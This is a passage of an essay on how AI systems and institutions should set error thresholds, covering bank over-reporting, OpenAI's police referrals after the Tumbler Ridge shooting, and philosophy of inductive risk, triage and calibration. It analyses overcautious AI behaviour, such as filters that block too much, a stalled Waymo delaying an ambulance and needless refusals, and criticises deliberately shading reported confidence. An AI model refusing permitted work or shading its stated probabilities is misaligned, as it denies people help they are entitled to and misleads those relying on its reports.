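Takáts models a single transfer, which is either legal or money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer and receive a signal, high or low, that is more often right than wrong. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer. The government sees the report but not the signal, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. The government chooses how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report.

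Suppose 2% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 transfers, 1,160 produce a high signal, and 180 of those (15.5%) are laundering. The other 8,840 include 20 cases of laundering (0.23%). A bank that has seen the signal saves money by reporting when

probability of laundering > cost of a report / (chance of discovery × fine).

The chance of discovery is the chance that the government would uncover laundering in an unreported transfer. If that chance is 1% and a report costs $100, a fine of $1 million sets the bar at 1%, and the bank reports only high-signal transfers. Doubling the fine halves the bar. A fine above about $4.4 million lowers the bar below 0.23%, so the bank reports everything.

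At that point the reports are useless, because the government receives 10,000 of them and already knew that 2% would concern laundering. Under the model's assumptions about the cost of investigations, it would prosecute about 124 of the 200 cases of laundering when the bank is selective and about 18 when the bank reports everything. The number falls partly because the government investigates less when it doesn't know where to look. But even if it spent as much as it does when the bank is selective, it would prosecute only about 47.

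Fines that are too low also fail, because the bank then saves money by not monitoring. As fines rise, prosecutions therefore first increase and then fall, a pattern Takáts calls the "Information Laffer curve". The highest fines produce the worst result, because the bank pays for monitoring and reports that help nobody.

Less obviously, fines should be lower when laundering is more harmful. The government investigates harder when the harm is greater, including by looking into transfers nobody reported, so a bank that doesn't report is more likely to be fined. If the harm in the example rose by a quarter, the largest fine that kept reports useful would drop from $4.4 million to about $3.5 million.

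Takáts's simplest remedy is to reduce the fines. Regulators could also offer a safe harbour, promising not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period. He also proposes charging banks for each report, because every extra report makes the others less useful. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, and each bank would still have a reason to be selective.

A fee is most useful when reports are cheap compared with monitoring, because any fine large enough to make a bank monitor its customers may then also make it report all of them. Takáts warns that technology could cause this problem by making reports cheaper, as an AI system that drafts them in seconds would.

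### Tests of the theory

American figures fit the theory. In 2002, FinCEN, the US agency that receives the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines for failure to file. In 2004 it imposed $35 million. Banks and similar institutions increased their annual number of reports by an average of about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering hardly changed. FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not a transaction was suspicious.

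These are national totals for a few years, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed investigators' work during that period, so the totals cannot show that higher fines caused the fall in prosecutions. Takáts offers his remedies as suggestions for debate.

Evidence from Europe is less favourable to the theory. Gara and colleagues found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports without lowering their quality. Unger and van Waarden describe the Netherlands as an exception to the pattern of over-reporting. The Italian result may be because inspectors can examine how well a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine for missed laundering punishes only failure to report. If so, stronger oversight need not produce useless reports, provided that it covers both missed and unnecessary reports.

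### The account OpenAI did not report

AI developers face a similar choice when a user seems to be planning violence. They may err cautiously by making a needless report to the police, or boldly by not reporting a real threat.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before contacting the police. Staff had debated contacting the police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026).

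On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school, according to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that she took her own life and that about 25 other people were injured.

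Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account. O'Leary wrote that the company already had a system for detecting banned users who return. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, families suing OpenAI say there was nothing to evade, because she followed the company's own instructions for opening a new account.

In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting, which no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the change may have started before the shooting.

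OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Trained staff review automated flags in context, and a few cases go on to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to other people. That wording is close to the old standard, so the threshold depends heavily on how staff interpret it.

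### Lawsuits and a lower threshold

The Tumbler Ridge shooting greatly increased OpenAI's share of the harm from a missed report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, seeking damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended contacting the police, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Omid (2026) reports in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has also called for "strong national safeguards" for AI.

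On 7 December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The company also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers help OpenAI defend ChatGPT's answers, but they also suggest that the company had plenty of evidence that something was wrong.

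If the plaintiffs win, AI companies will face something like the fines in Takáts's model, with damages for missed threats and nothing comparable for needless reports. A mass shooting is much harder to hide than money laundering, so a missed attacker is very likely to come to light. If each missed attacker cost a company $100 million and each report cost it $1,000 in staff time, the company would save money by reporting any user with more than a one-in-100,000 chance of carrying out an attack.

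The best threshold for everyone is probably much higher than the company's. Suppose an attack would kill eight people, each death is valued at $10 million, the police prevent one in four reported attacks, and a needless report does $50,000 of harm to the user and the police. Reporting then does more good than harm when the chance of an attack is above about one in 400. That is 250 times the company's threshold, although 399 of every 400 users at that level of risk would still be harmless.

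These invented figures can also illustrate the loss of information that Takáts describes. If extra reports kept the police so busy that they prevented only one attack in 20, the best threshold would rise to about one in 80.

One terrible mistake doesn't prove that OpenAI's old threshold was too strict. If 5,000 accounts had looked as alarming as Van Rootselaar's and only she had gone on to attack anyone, each account would have had a one in 5,000 chance of belonging to an attacker. Under the same assumptions, reporting all of them would have done more harm than good. OpenAI has not said how many similar accounts it banned without telling the police.

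OpenAI has said that it made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries were involved or how many reports led to charges. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it is clearly not reporting everyone who mentions violence. Concern for its users' privacy, or for its reputation on privacy, may still make it reluctant to report.

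Under limits OpenAI announced in October, ChatGPT gives less detail about past mass attacks, even when the information is available elsewhere and regardless of why the user asks, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Teenagers lose practical information about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Reuters, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can also end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

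The new limits harm historians and journalists who need those details, while reducing OpenAI's risk of another lawsuit. The timing suggests that liability and publicity influenced the decision, but the company may also have concluded that the limits will save lives.

### Privacy and false reports

A needless report can do a lot of harm. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. If the accusation is true, the report may have saved the child's life. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

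The search for threats also affects people whom OpenAI never reports. To find a few dangerous users, the company scans a vast number of private conversations, and its staff read some of them. Users who know this may stop telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts, including some whom it might have persuaded to get help. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, though very critical of OpenAI, accepts that sharing such information with the police raises real privacy concerns.

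More flags also mean more work for reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. If the number of flags grows faster than the staff, a lower threshold could delay the most important reports.

People who are wrongly reported have little power to make OpenAI bear these harms. Many may never learn that the company contacted the police. OpenAI's published procedure lets users appeal a ban but does not mention appealing a report.

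The imbalance is even greater when the company itself is the target. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks, one over an alleged threat against its chief executive, and has published no threshold for such reports. The San Francisco Focal, a little-known local outlet, counts five reported threats in Claude chats this year in *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). It also says that Anthropic handed over users' details even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. If that is accurate, it is what the cost model predicts, because a company would bear most of the harm from an attack on its staff and very little from a false report. But employers also have good reasons to take threats against their staff seriously,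 so the reports may still have been right.

### How to tell whether the threshold is too low

The most useful evidence would be what the police found in the cases that only just qualified for a report. Even if they found real preparations for violence in 40 of 200 reported cases, the lower threshold might have added only false reports, because all 40 might have been obvious cases that OpenAI would have reported under its old criteria. OpenAI already assesses the level of risk in serious cases, so it could publish the results for each level.

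The police could record whether they found a weapon, a plan or an intended victim, as well as any searches and detentions of people who turned out to be harmless. Counting later attacks instead would be misleading, because a report that prevents an attack can look needless afterwards.

Even with these records, getting an answer could take years. If the police found no real threat in 200 borderline cases, the true rate of real threats could still be as high as about 1.5%, well above the one-in-400 threshold in the example. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 400 would take about 1,200 such cases with no real threat. At the current pace, OpenAI would need about a year and a half to make that many reports, even if every one were borderline.

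OpenAI would also have to track a sample of users whom it banned for violence but did not report. If several of them later committed serious attacks, the threshold might still be too high. The share of reports that the police follow up also matters. If it fell steadily as reports increased, that would suggest that the extra reports were making the rest less useful.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. According to Rijo, it has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing the number of reports by country. Sharma said the company also refused to give British Columbia the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A federal judge has since ruled that the conversations cannot stay sealed as a whole, so outsiders may soon be able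 to judge how strong the warning signs were in June 2025.

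## How should acceptable error depend on the stakes and on who is harmed?

The worse a wrong action is compared with a needless refusal, the surer a system should be before it acts. The cost model turns this into a threshold, but somebody has to decide how bad each error is. Records of how often a payroll assistant is right cannot show how bad a short pay packet is compared with an hour of a clerk's time, or whether a saving for one person can make up for another person's loss.

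### Reporting a probability and leaving the choice to others

Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists can avoid value judgements. Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compares the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. A 95% probability might be enough for the buckles but much too low for the drug. The philosopher Carl Hempel later coined the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

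Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will fail one of them. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each apply a different threshold to it.

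Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 95% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which also requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that his view faced difficulties that might be fatal. Rudner's objection often matters little in practice, because a small error in a probability matters only if it moves a case across somebody's decision threshold.

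The bigger problem, according to Douglas (2000) in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, is that value judgements enter before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists checked slides of rat livers for tumours, and some slides were borderline. Calling borderline slides harmless risks weak regulation and damage to public health, while calling them cancerous risks needless costs for industry. Pathologists evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and got a different tumour count each time. The paper industry requested the 1990 evaluation, in which seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation as a result.

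Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this. Rats on the two higher doses had visible liver damage, so an expert could recognize their slides, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups. A regulator who received only the final probability of cancer would not have known how the pathologists had classified the borderline cases.

AI systems can inherit judgements of this kind from their training data. A misuse filter learns from requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. If the labellers mark every doubtful chemistry question as harmful, the filter will assign high probabilities of harm to them. It may then block too much even if its developer chooses a sensible threshold. A calibration test that uses the same labels will not reveal the problem.

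Jeffrey's reply also assumes that somebody else will make the decision, but many AI systems have to act. A driverless car at a dark traffic signal must either go or wait. Even if its developer declines to set a confidence threshold for going, the car still has one, since always going amounts to a threshold of zero and always waiting to one above 100%. The car could hand the decision to a remote worker, but somebody must still decide how unsure it should be before it asks.

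Jeffrey did mention an alternative that suits such systems better, which is for a scientist to make a separate decision for each use of the vaccine. An AI system can likewise apply one threshold for children and another for monkeys, but somebody has to choose both thresholds. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that formal methods cannot resolve trade-offs like these. Courts and trauma services have had to resolve them anyway, and have been unusually open about which error they prefer.

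### Blackstone's ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If correct verdicts do no harm, a court should convict only when

p > 10/(10 + 1) = 10/11, or about 0.91,

where p is the probability of guilt. At exactly that probability, eleven similar defendants would include ten guilty people and one innocent one on average. Convicting all eleven would be as bad as acquitting them all. The payroll rule would give 90% for the same ratio, because a handover always takes up a clerk's time, whereas acquitting an innocent person costs nothing in this model.

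The ratio describes how bad the two errors are, not how many of each a court will make. If 1,000 defendants each have a 95% chance of being guilty, the court convicts them all, punishing 50 innocent people and freeing no guilty ones. If the chance is 85%, it acquits them all and frees 850 guilty people. The court applied the same ratio in both cases, so nobody can work out a court's values, or an AI developer's, from error counts alone.

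The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan objected in *Deadly Dilemmas* (2008) that arguments for strict standards of proof tend to overlook the people whom wrongly acquitted criminals later harm. If those later crimes made a wrongful acquittal three times as bad as Blackstone's ratio implies, the threshold for conviction would fall to 10/13, or about 77%. A common answer is that the state itself punishes the innocent defendant but only fails to prevent the later crimes. AI refusals also raise the question of whether the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it should count.

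### How many needless trips is one missed injury worth?

Ambulance crews in the United States must decide whether to take an injured person to a specialised trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. Undertriage means taking a seriously injured patient to an ordinary hospital, and overtriage means taking someone with minor or moderate injuries to a trauma centre. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives targets of at most 5% for undertriage and 35% for overtriage. Overtriage mainly wastes scarce resources, and the guideline explains that trauma systems accept more of it to avoid deaths. In one major study, seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if they went to a top-level trauma centre.

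In 2006 the American College of Surgeons, which inspects and verifies trauma centres, recommended rates of 30% to 50% for overtriage and less than 5% to 10% for undertriage, and in 2014 it lowered the overtriage figure to 25% to 35%, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*.

The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025) requires centres to review their overtriage and undertriage rates, but neither that requirement nor the standard on calling out the trauma team includes a numerical limit. In its *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As*, the College tells centres to use the 2022 edition independently of earlier ones, so the familiar percentages now look more like shared targets than conditions of approval. Some states keep their own figures. Iowa's health department (Iowa HHS)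 lists an "optimal goal" of less than 5% undertriage. The College released another edition in October 2026, which takes effect in October 2027.

Trauma systems meet the target for overtriage, the less serious error, but miss the target for undertriage. A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found overtriage of 12% to 31% and undertriage of 14% to 34%. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, no inclusive trauma system keeps undertriage below the American limit of 5%, or even the Dutch limit of 10%, without unacceptable overtriage. A strict target can show which error people think is worse, but it does not help a crew recognise internal bleeding at the roadside.

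Targets also give little guidance on how many needless trips are worth accepting to catch one more serious injury. If 100 of 1,000 patients are seriously injured, the two limits allow 5 missed patients and 315 needless trips. This does not imply that one missed patient is as bad as 63 needless trips, because the number of needless trips for each serious injury caught varies between the criteria for sending patients to a trauma centre.

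*Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria* shows how much those rates can differ. It examined the rules for calling out the trauma team at a Swiss hospital over three years. One rule depended on how the accident had happened. Dropping it for people in cars and trucks would have avoided 257 needless call-outs and missed 8 additional serious injuries, or about 32 call-outs avoided for each injury missed. Another rule depended on the patient's level of consciousness. Making it stricter would have avoided 28 needless call-outs and missed 9 additional serious injuries, or about three to one. A hospital that considers a missed injury as bad as ten needless call-outs should make only the first change.

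An overall rate can also hide which patients are being missed. Undertriage in the United States is highest among older adults, and ordinary hospitals treat half of the older adults who are seriously injured. Among children, undertriage reaches 51% in some research. *Severely Injured Trauma Patients Are Undertriaged at Nontrauma Centers* (2025) reports that 58% of severely injured adults who first went to an ordinary hospital or a lower-level trauma centre were never transferred to a higher-level one. Patients aged 80 or over and those with public insurance were less likely to be transferred.

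Some of this may be reasonable, because studies disagree about how much trauma centres help older patients. But suppose 20 of 100 seriously injured patients are older, and an ambulance service misses five, all of them older. The service meets the 5% target but misses a quarter of its older patients. An AI system that meets a target on average could fail one group just as badly.

### Who may choose the threshold?

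People who would be harmed by both kinds of error are in the best position to choose between them. When nobody would be harmed by both, someone accountable to everyone at risk should choose. How much a developer may decide on its own therefore depends on who would be harmed.

In personal advice, overconfidence and underconfidence often harm the same person, the user. Suppose two runners with sore knees ask an AI system whether they can run a marathon on Sunday, and each has an 80% chance of finishing without an injury. The first thinks an injury would be twice as bad as missing the race, and the second thinks it would be ten times as bad. The expected harm from running equals 0.4 missed races for the first runner and 2 for the second, compared with 1 for skipping it. The first should therefore run and the second should not, so any rule that gives both the same advice will be wrong for one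 of them.

Jeffrey's division of labour works well here. The system can state the probability and let each runner decide. John Stuart Mill defended this kind of freedom in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with their choices. The argument is weaker for people in a crisis and for children, to whom Mill did not apply it. A developer also has to choose a default for the many users who never state a preference, and that default should be easy to change.

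When a question involves dangerous knowledge, the two kinds of error harm different people. If a filter wrongly blocks a toxicologist's question about a poison, the toxicologist loses time, but if it lets a poisoner's question through, a stranger may die. The user should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because the stranger never agreed to it. But a developer that worries mostly about its reputation isn't an impartial judge either. A public authority could limit the risk that a system may impose on outsiders, and the developer could then apply that limit to particular requests.

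The toxicologist's loss should still count in full. A good way to reduce it is to check who is asking. Vetting provides evidence that a particular user is unlikely to be a poisoner, so more of that user's requests fall within the maximum acceptable risk, which stays the same for everyone.

When an AI errs on the side of caution, outsiders sometimes bear the harm. A driverless car that stops in the road whenever it is unsure protects its passengers from a crash and its owner from blame. During the San Francisco blackout, one such car, a Waymo, delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The patient inside had no contract with Waymo and no say in how cautious its cars should be. If the company alone chooses how unsure a car must be before it stops, it can shift risk from its customers to other people, even without intending to.

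A city or a state regulator is better placed to choose, because it answers to both the patient and the passengers. It could limit how long a car may block a lane, or require a car to pull over before it waits for help. Pulling over may do more good than any change in the threshold, because it lets the ambulance through even though the passengers still have to wait.

With disaster warnings, the same public is harmed by both false alarms and missed warnings. Over a lifetime, a resident of a town with frequent tornadoes will probably take shelter many times for nothing, and might one day die because no warning came. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone who had an equal chance of being anyone in a society would choose whatever gave its members the highest average welfare. Residents who do not know whose house the next tornado will hit are nearly in that position in real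 life. A public weather service can therefore aim for the lowest total harm with fewer objections than a filter's operator or a car company could.

Even these residents don't share the harm equally. Someone in a mobile home gains more from an early warning than someone with a basement, and false alarms do more harm to a worker who loses an hour's pay each time. The weather service should ask different groups of residents what errors they would accept. It could also send different advice to people in mobile homes without changing the forecast.

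### Irreversible mistakes and the value of waiting

Many people think a system should be especially careful when a mistake would be permanent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave this idea a precise defence in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If one option is permanent and better information may arrive later, waiting has value because it leaves time to use that information. Someone who compares only acting now with never acting will overlook this value.

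Suppose an AI agent is about to delete an archive that has a 90% chance of being useless. Deleting a useless archive saves $1,000, while deleting one that somebody needs loses $5,000. Deleting it now has an expected gain of $400 (0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000), so it beats keeping the archive forever. But if the agent can ask the owner and get an answer tomorrow, and one more day of storage costs $10, waiting has an expected gain of $890 (0.9 × $1,000 − $10), because the agent would then delete the archive only if it is useless.

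Waiting can also cause permanent harm. A stroke patient who waits a day for advice may never recover, and a student whose question goes unanswered may miss the only deadline for a scholarship. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports a delay only if useful information is likely to arrive and the delay leaves the other options open. If the archive's owner has left the company and nobody else knows what the archive contains, asking again tomorrow won't help.

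An agent can often avoid the dilemma by making its action reversible. If it moves the archive to cheap storage for a month before deleting it, a wrong guess about its value does little harm, so the agent can act on much lower confidence.

### Is refusing the same as allowing harm?

If doing harm is worse than allowing it, a system should need more confidence to act than a simple sum of harms implies. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended this distinction in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), arguing that people's bodies and lives belong to them. If others could harm someone whenever that led to a better overall outcome, the person would have no real authority over what happens to them. Failing to help someone does not deny that authority in the same way.

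James Rachels attacked the moral distinction between killing and letting die in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but sees his cousin accidentally slip under the water and watches him drown. Jones seems just as wicked as Smith, although he only allowed the death. Defenders of the distinction reply that it can matter in general without mattering in every case, and that the terrible motives in both cases may distract from it. Their reply seems right, but it also means that "the system only refused" is not a complete excuse.

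A refusal doesn't always count as merely allowing harm, either. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan argues that whether withdrawing protection counts as doing harm or allowing it depends partly on who was providing the protection and whether it still needed their help. Someone who stops providing their own continuing aid usually allows harm, while someone who removes protection that another person has provided does harm.

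By this test, a chatbot that declines a medical question normally allows whatever harm follows, because the user is no worse off than if the chatbot did not exist. An agent that locks doctors out of a hospital's records does harm, since the doctors had access to those records without its help. The stalled car also does harm, because it blocks an ambulance that would otherwise have got through. A tutoring system that stops halfway through a course is harder to classify. It withdraws its own help, but the student may have turned down other teachers because of it.

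Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that the distinction applies to people who set policies. Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) that a government always chooses between one set of rules and another, so it can't treat the deaths under its chosen rules as something it merely allowed. A developer that sets one threshold for millions of users is in a similar position, because it knows roughly how many people each kind of error will harm and deliberately chooses the mix of errors. The distinction may therefore give an agent good reason to hesitate before a drastic step, but it gives the developer much less reason to discount the harm from refusals across a whole service.

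### Many small losses against one grave loss

The earlier calculation of how many needless blocks are worth accepting to prevent one attack simply added up the harms. Suppose a filter wastes five minutes for each of 10 million users and saves one life. Together, the users lose 50 million minutes, or about 95 years. If only the total time lost matters, the filter does more harm than good, because hardly anyone has 95 years left to live.

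T. M. Scanlon argues against this kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that Jones, a technician, has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many viewers there are, because none of them would suffer anything close to what he is suffering, and no single person suffers their combined loss. By the same reasoning, 10 million users who each lose five minutes have no serious complaint against a filter that prevents a murder.

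Alastair Norcross replied to views like this in *Comparing Harms* (1997) with the example of speed limits. We let people drive at speeds that we know will kill some of them, even though most drivers gain only a little convenience. If small benefits could never outweigh a death, governments would have to impose extremely low speed limits everywhere, which hardly anyone accepts. Scanlon's supporters can answer that each driver accepts a tiny risk for a benefit, whereas Jones is certain to suffer. That answer is a weaker defense of filters than it might seem, because nobody knows in advance who an attacker's victim will be, and most of the model's users could be that victim.

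Alex Voorhoeve offers a compromise in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Smaller losses count against a grave one only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. Enough lost legs can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can. If we set filters this way, wasted minutes would not count when lives are at stake, but the loss of a year's medical research would. This approach requires a line between relevant and irrelevant losses, and any exact line will look arbitrary.

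Developers should in any case check whether the supposedly small losses are all small. If an AI needlessly refuses to answer a million people's medical questions, nearly all of them may lose only a few minutes, but ten might die because they did not go to hospital in time. Each of those deaths is a serious harm in itself, so Scanlon's argument against adding up minor inconveniences gives no reason to ignore them.

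### Precaution when both choices are risky

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for accepting more errors on the side of caution. In the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of the principle require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe.

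Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries risks. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe may prevent side effects, but patients may die while they wait. The principle would forbid both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein argues that people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. It is easy to make that mistake with AI systems, because a harmful answer can become a news story while a harmful refusal usually leaves no record.

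In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner limits when the precautionary principle applies. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and cannot accept some of the outcomes that the riskier options could lead to. He adds that the outcomes they consider must be realistic, so an imaginary disaster cannot justify a precaution.

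Jeffrey had discussed the same rule, under the name "minimax", in his reply to Rudner. He called it a counsel of extreme pessimism because it treats nature as an opponent that always picks whatever would hurt the decision-maker most. But he conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise, and said that philosophers lacked an account of when. Gardiner's conditions are a reasonable attempt at such an account.

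These conditions fit some AI deployments much better than others. Nobody has good figures for the chance that a new model will help someone create an unfamiliar pathogen, and the worst outcome is unacceptable, so two of the conditions hold. The condition that society cares little about the gains is less clearly met, because the same model might help to develop vaccines. A developer that gives vetted researchers access can keep many of those gains, which makes precaution towards everyone else easier to defend. For the runner with a sore knee, the probabilities are known and neither outcome is a catastrophe, so an ordinary comparison of expected harms is enough. When it is unclear whether a self-driving car should make way for an ambulance, either choice could kill someone, so a rule based only on the worst outcome cannot settle whether the car should move.

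## Should a system shade its confidence or only move its threshold?

Once a company has decided how bad each kind of error is, it can build that judgement into an AI system in two ways. It can change the threshold for acting and leave the system's probabilities alone, or it can shade the probabilities, which means deliberately reporting a number above or below the best estimate. The standard advice is to report honest probabilities and set the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is.

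With a single user, shading confidence and moving the threshold can lead to the same decisions. Payroll assistant A, which understates its confidence by 15 points, behaves under a 75% threshold like a calibrated assistant under a 90% threshold. Problems arise when several users rely on the same reported confidence.

Suppose two companies use the same payroll assistant. For the first, a wrong answer is as bad as 2.5 handovers, so its threshold is 60%. For the second, a wrong answer is as bad as ten handovers, so its threshold is 90%. The table shows what each company does with an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, and how much it wastes, counting a handover as 1.

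| Reported confidence | Company with a 60% threshold | Company with a 90% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (honest) | Acts, wastes nothing | Hands over, wastes nothing |
| 55% (shaded down) | Hands over, wastes 0.5 | Hands over, wastes nothing |
| 92% (shaded up) | Acts, wastes nothing | Acts, wastes 1 |

A developer might lower the system's stated confidence to protect the second company, or raise it because the first company's staff tend to ignore good advice. Either change harms the other company.

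Shading down can also apply the same caution twice. If the developer subtracts 15 points for safety and the second company, not knowing this, applies its 90% threshold, the assistant needs a 105% chance of being right before it can answer, so it hands over everything, which neither of them wanted.

### The worst loss from trusting the numbers

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turn this objection into a measure called calibration decision loss. They imagine a user who takes every stated probability at face value and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. They then work out how much better the user would have done if someone had first replaced each stated probability with the observed frequency:

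loss for one user = average payoff with corrected probabilities − average payoff with stated probabilities.

Calibration decision loss is the largest such loss for any user and any decision, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

In their example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half. It actually rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second, so the expected calibration error is 20 points. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, because the corrected numbers would lead to the same choices. Someone with a threshold of 30% does lose, because they carry an umbrella on the 40% days and would leave it at home if they knew the real chance was 20%.

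The measure is zero only for perfect calibration, so any shading of calibrated numbers hurts some possible user. Hu and Wu also show how large the harm can be:

(expected calibration error)² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × expected calibration error.

If a calibrated system shades every probability it reports by 5 percentage points, the worst-affected user loses between 0.0025 and 0.1 on average, where 1 is the gap between the best and worst payoffs. A loss of 0.1 hardly matters when someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it matters a great deal if the worst payoff is a death.

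*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can estimate this loss reliably from a finite sample. If a forecaster never states exactly the same probability twice, each probability has only one outcome, so its observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster then looks miscalibrated. In the paper's example, the apparent loss is at least one ninth, however much data there is.

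One proposed solution is for users to round the probabilities before acting on them. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a measure for users who do roughly this, and it needs little more than the theoretical minimum of data. An older method based on rounding uses about ten levels for a thousand outcomes and a hundred levels for a million. A developer can therefore support a promise of honest probabilities only at a fairly coarse scale, and a user shouldn't read much into the difference between 81% and 82%.

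### Exaggerating for people who ignore good advice

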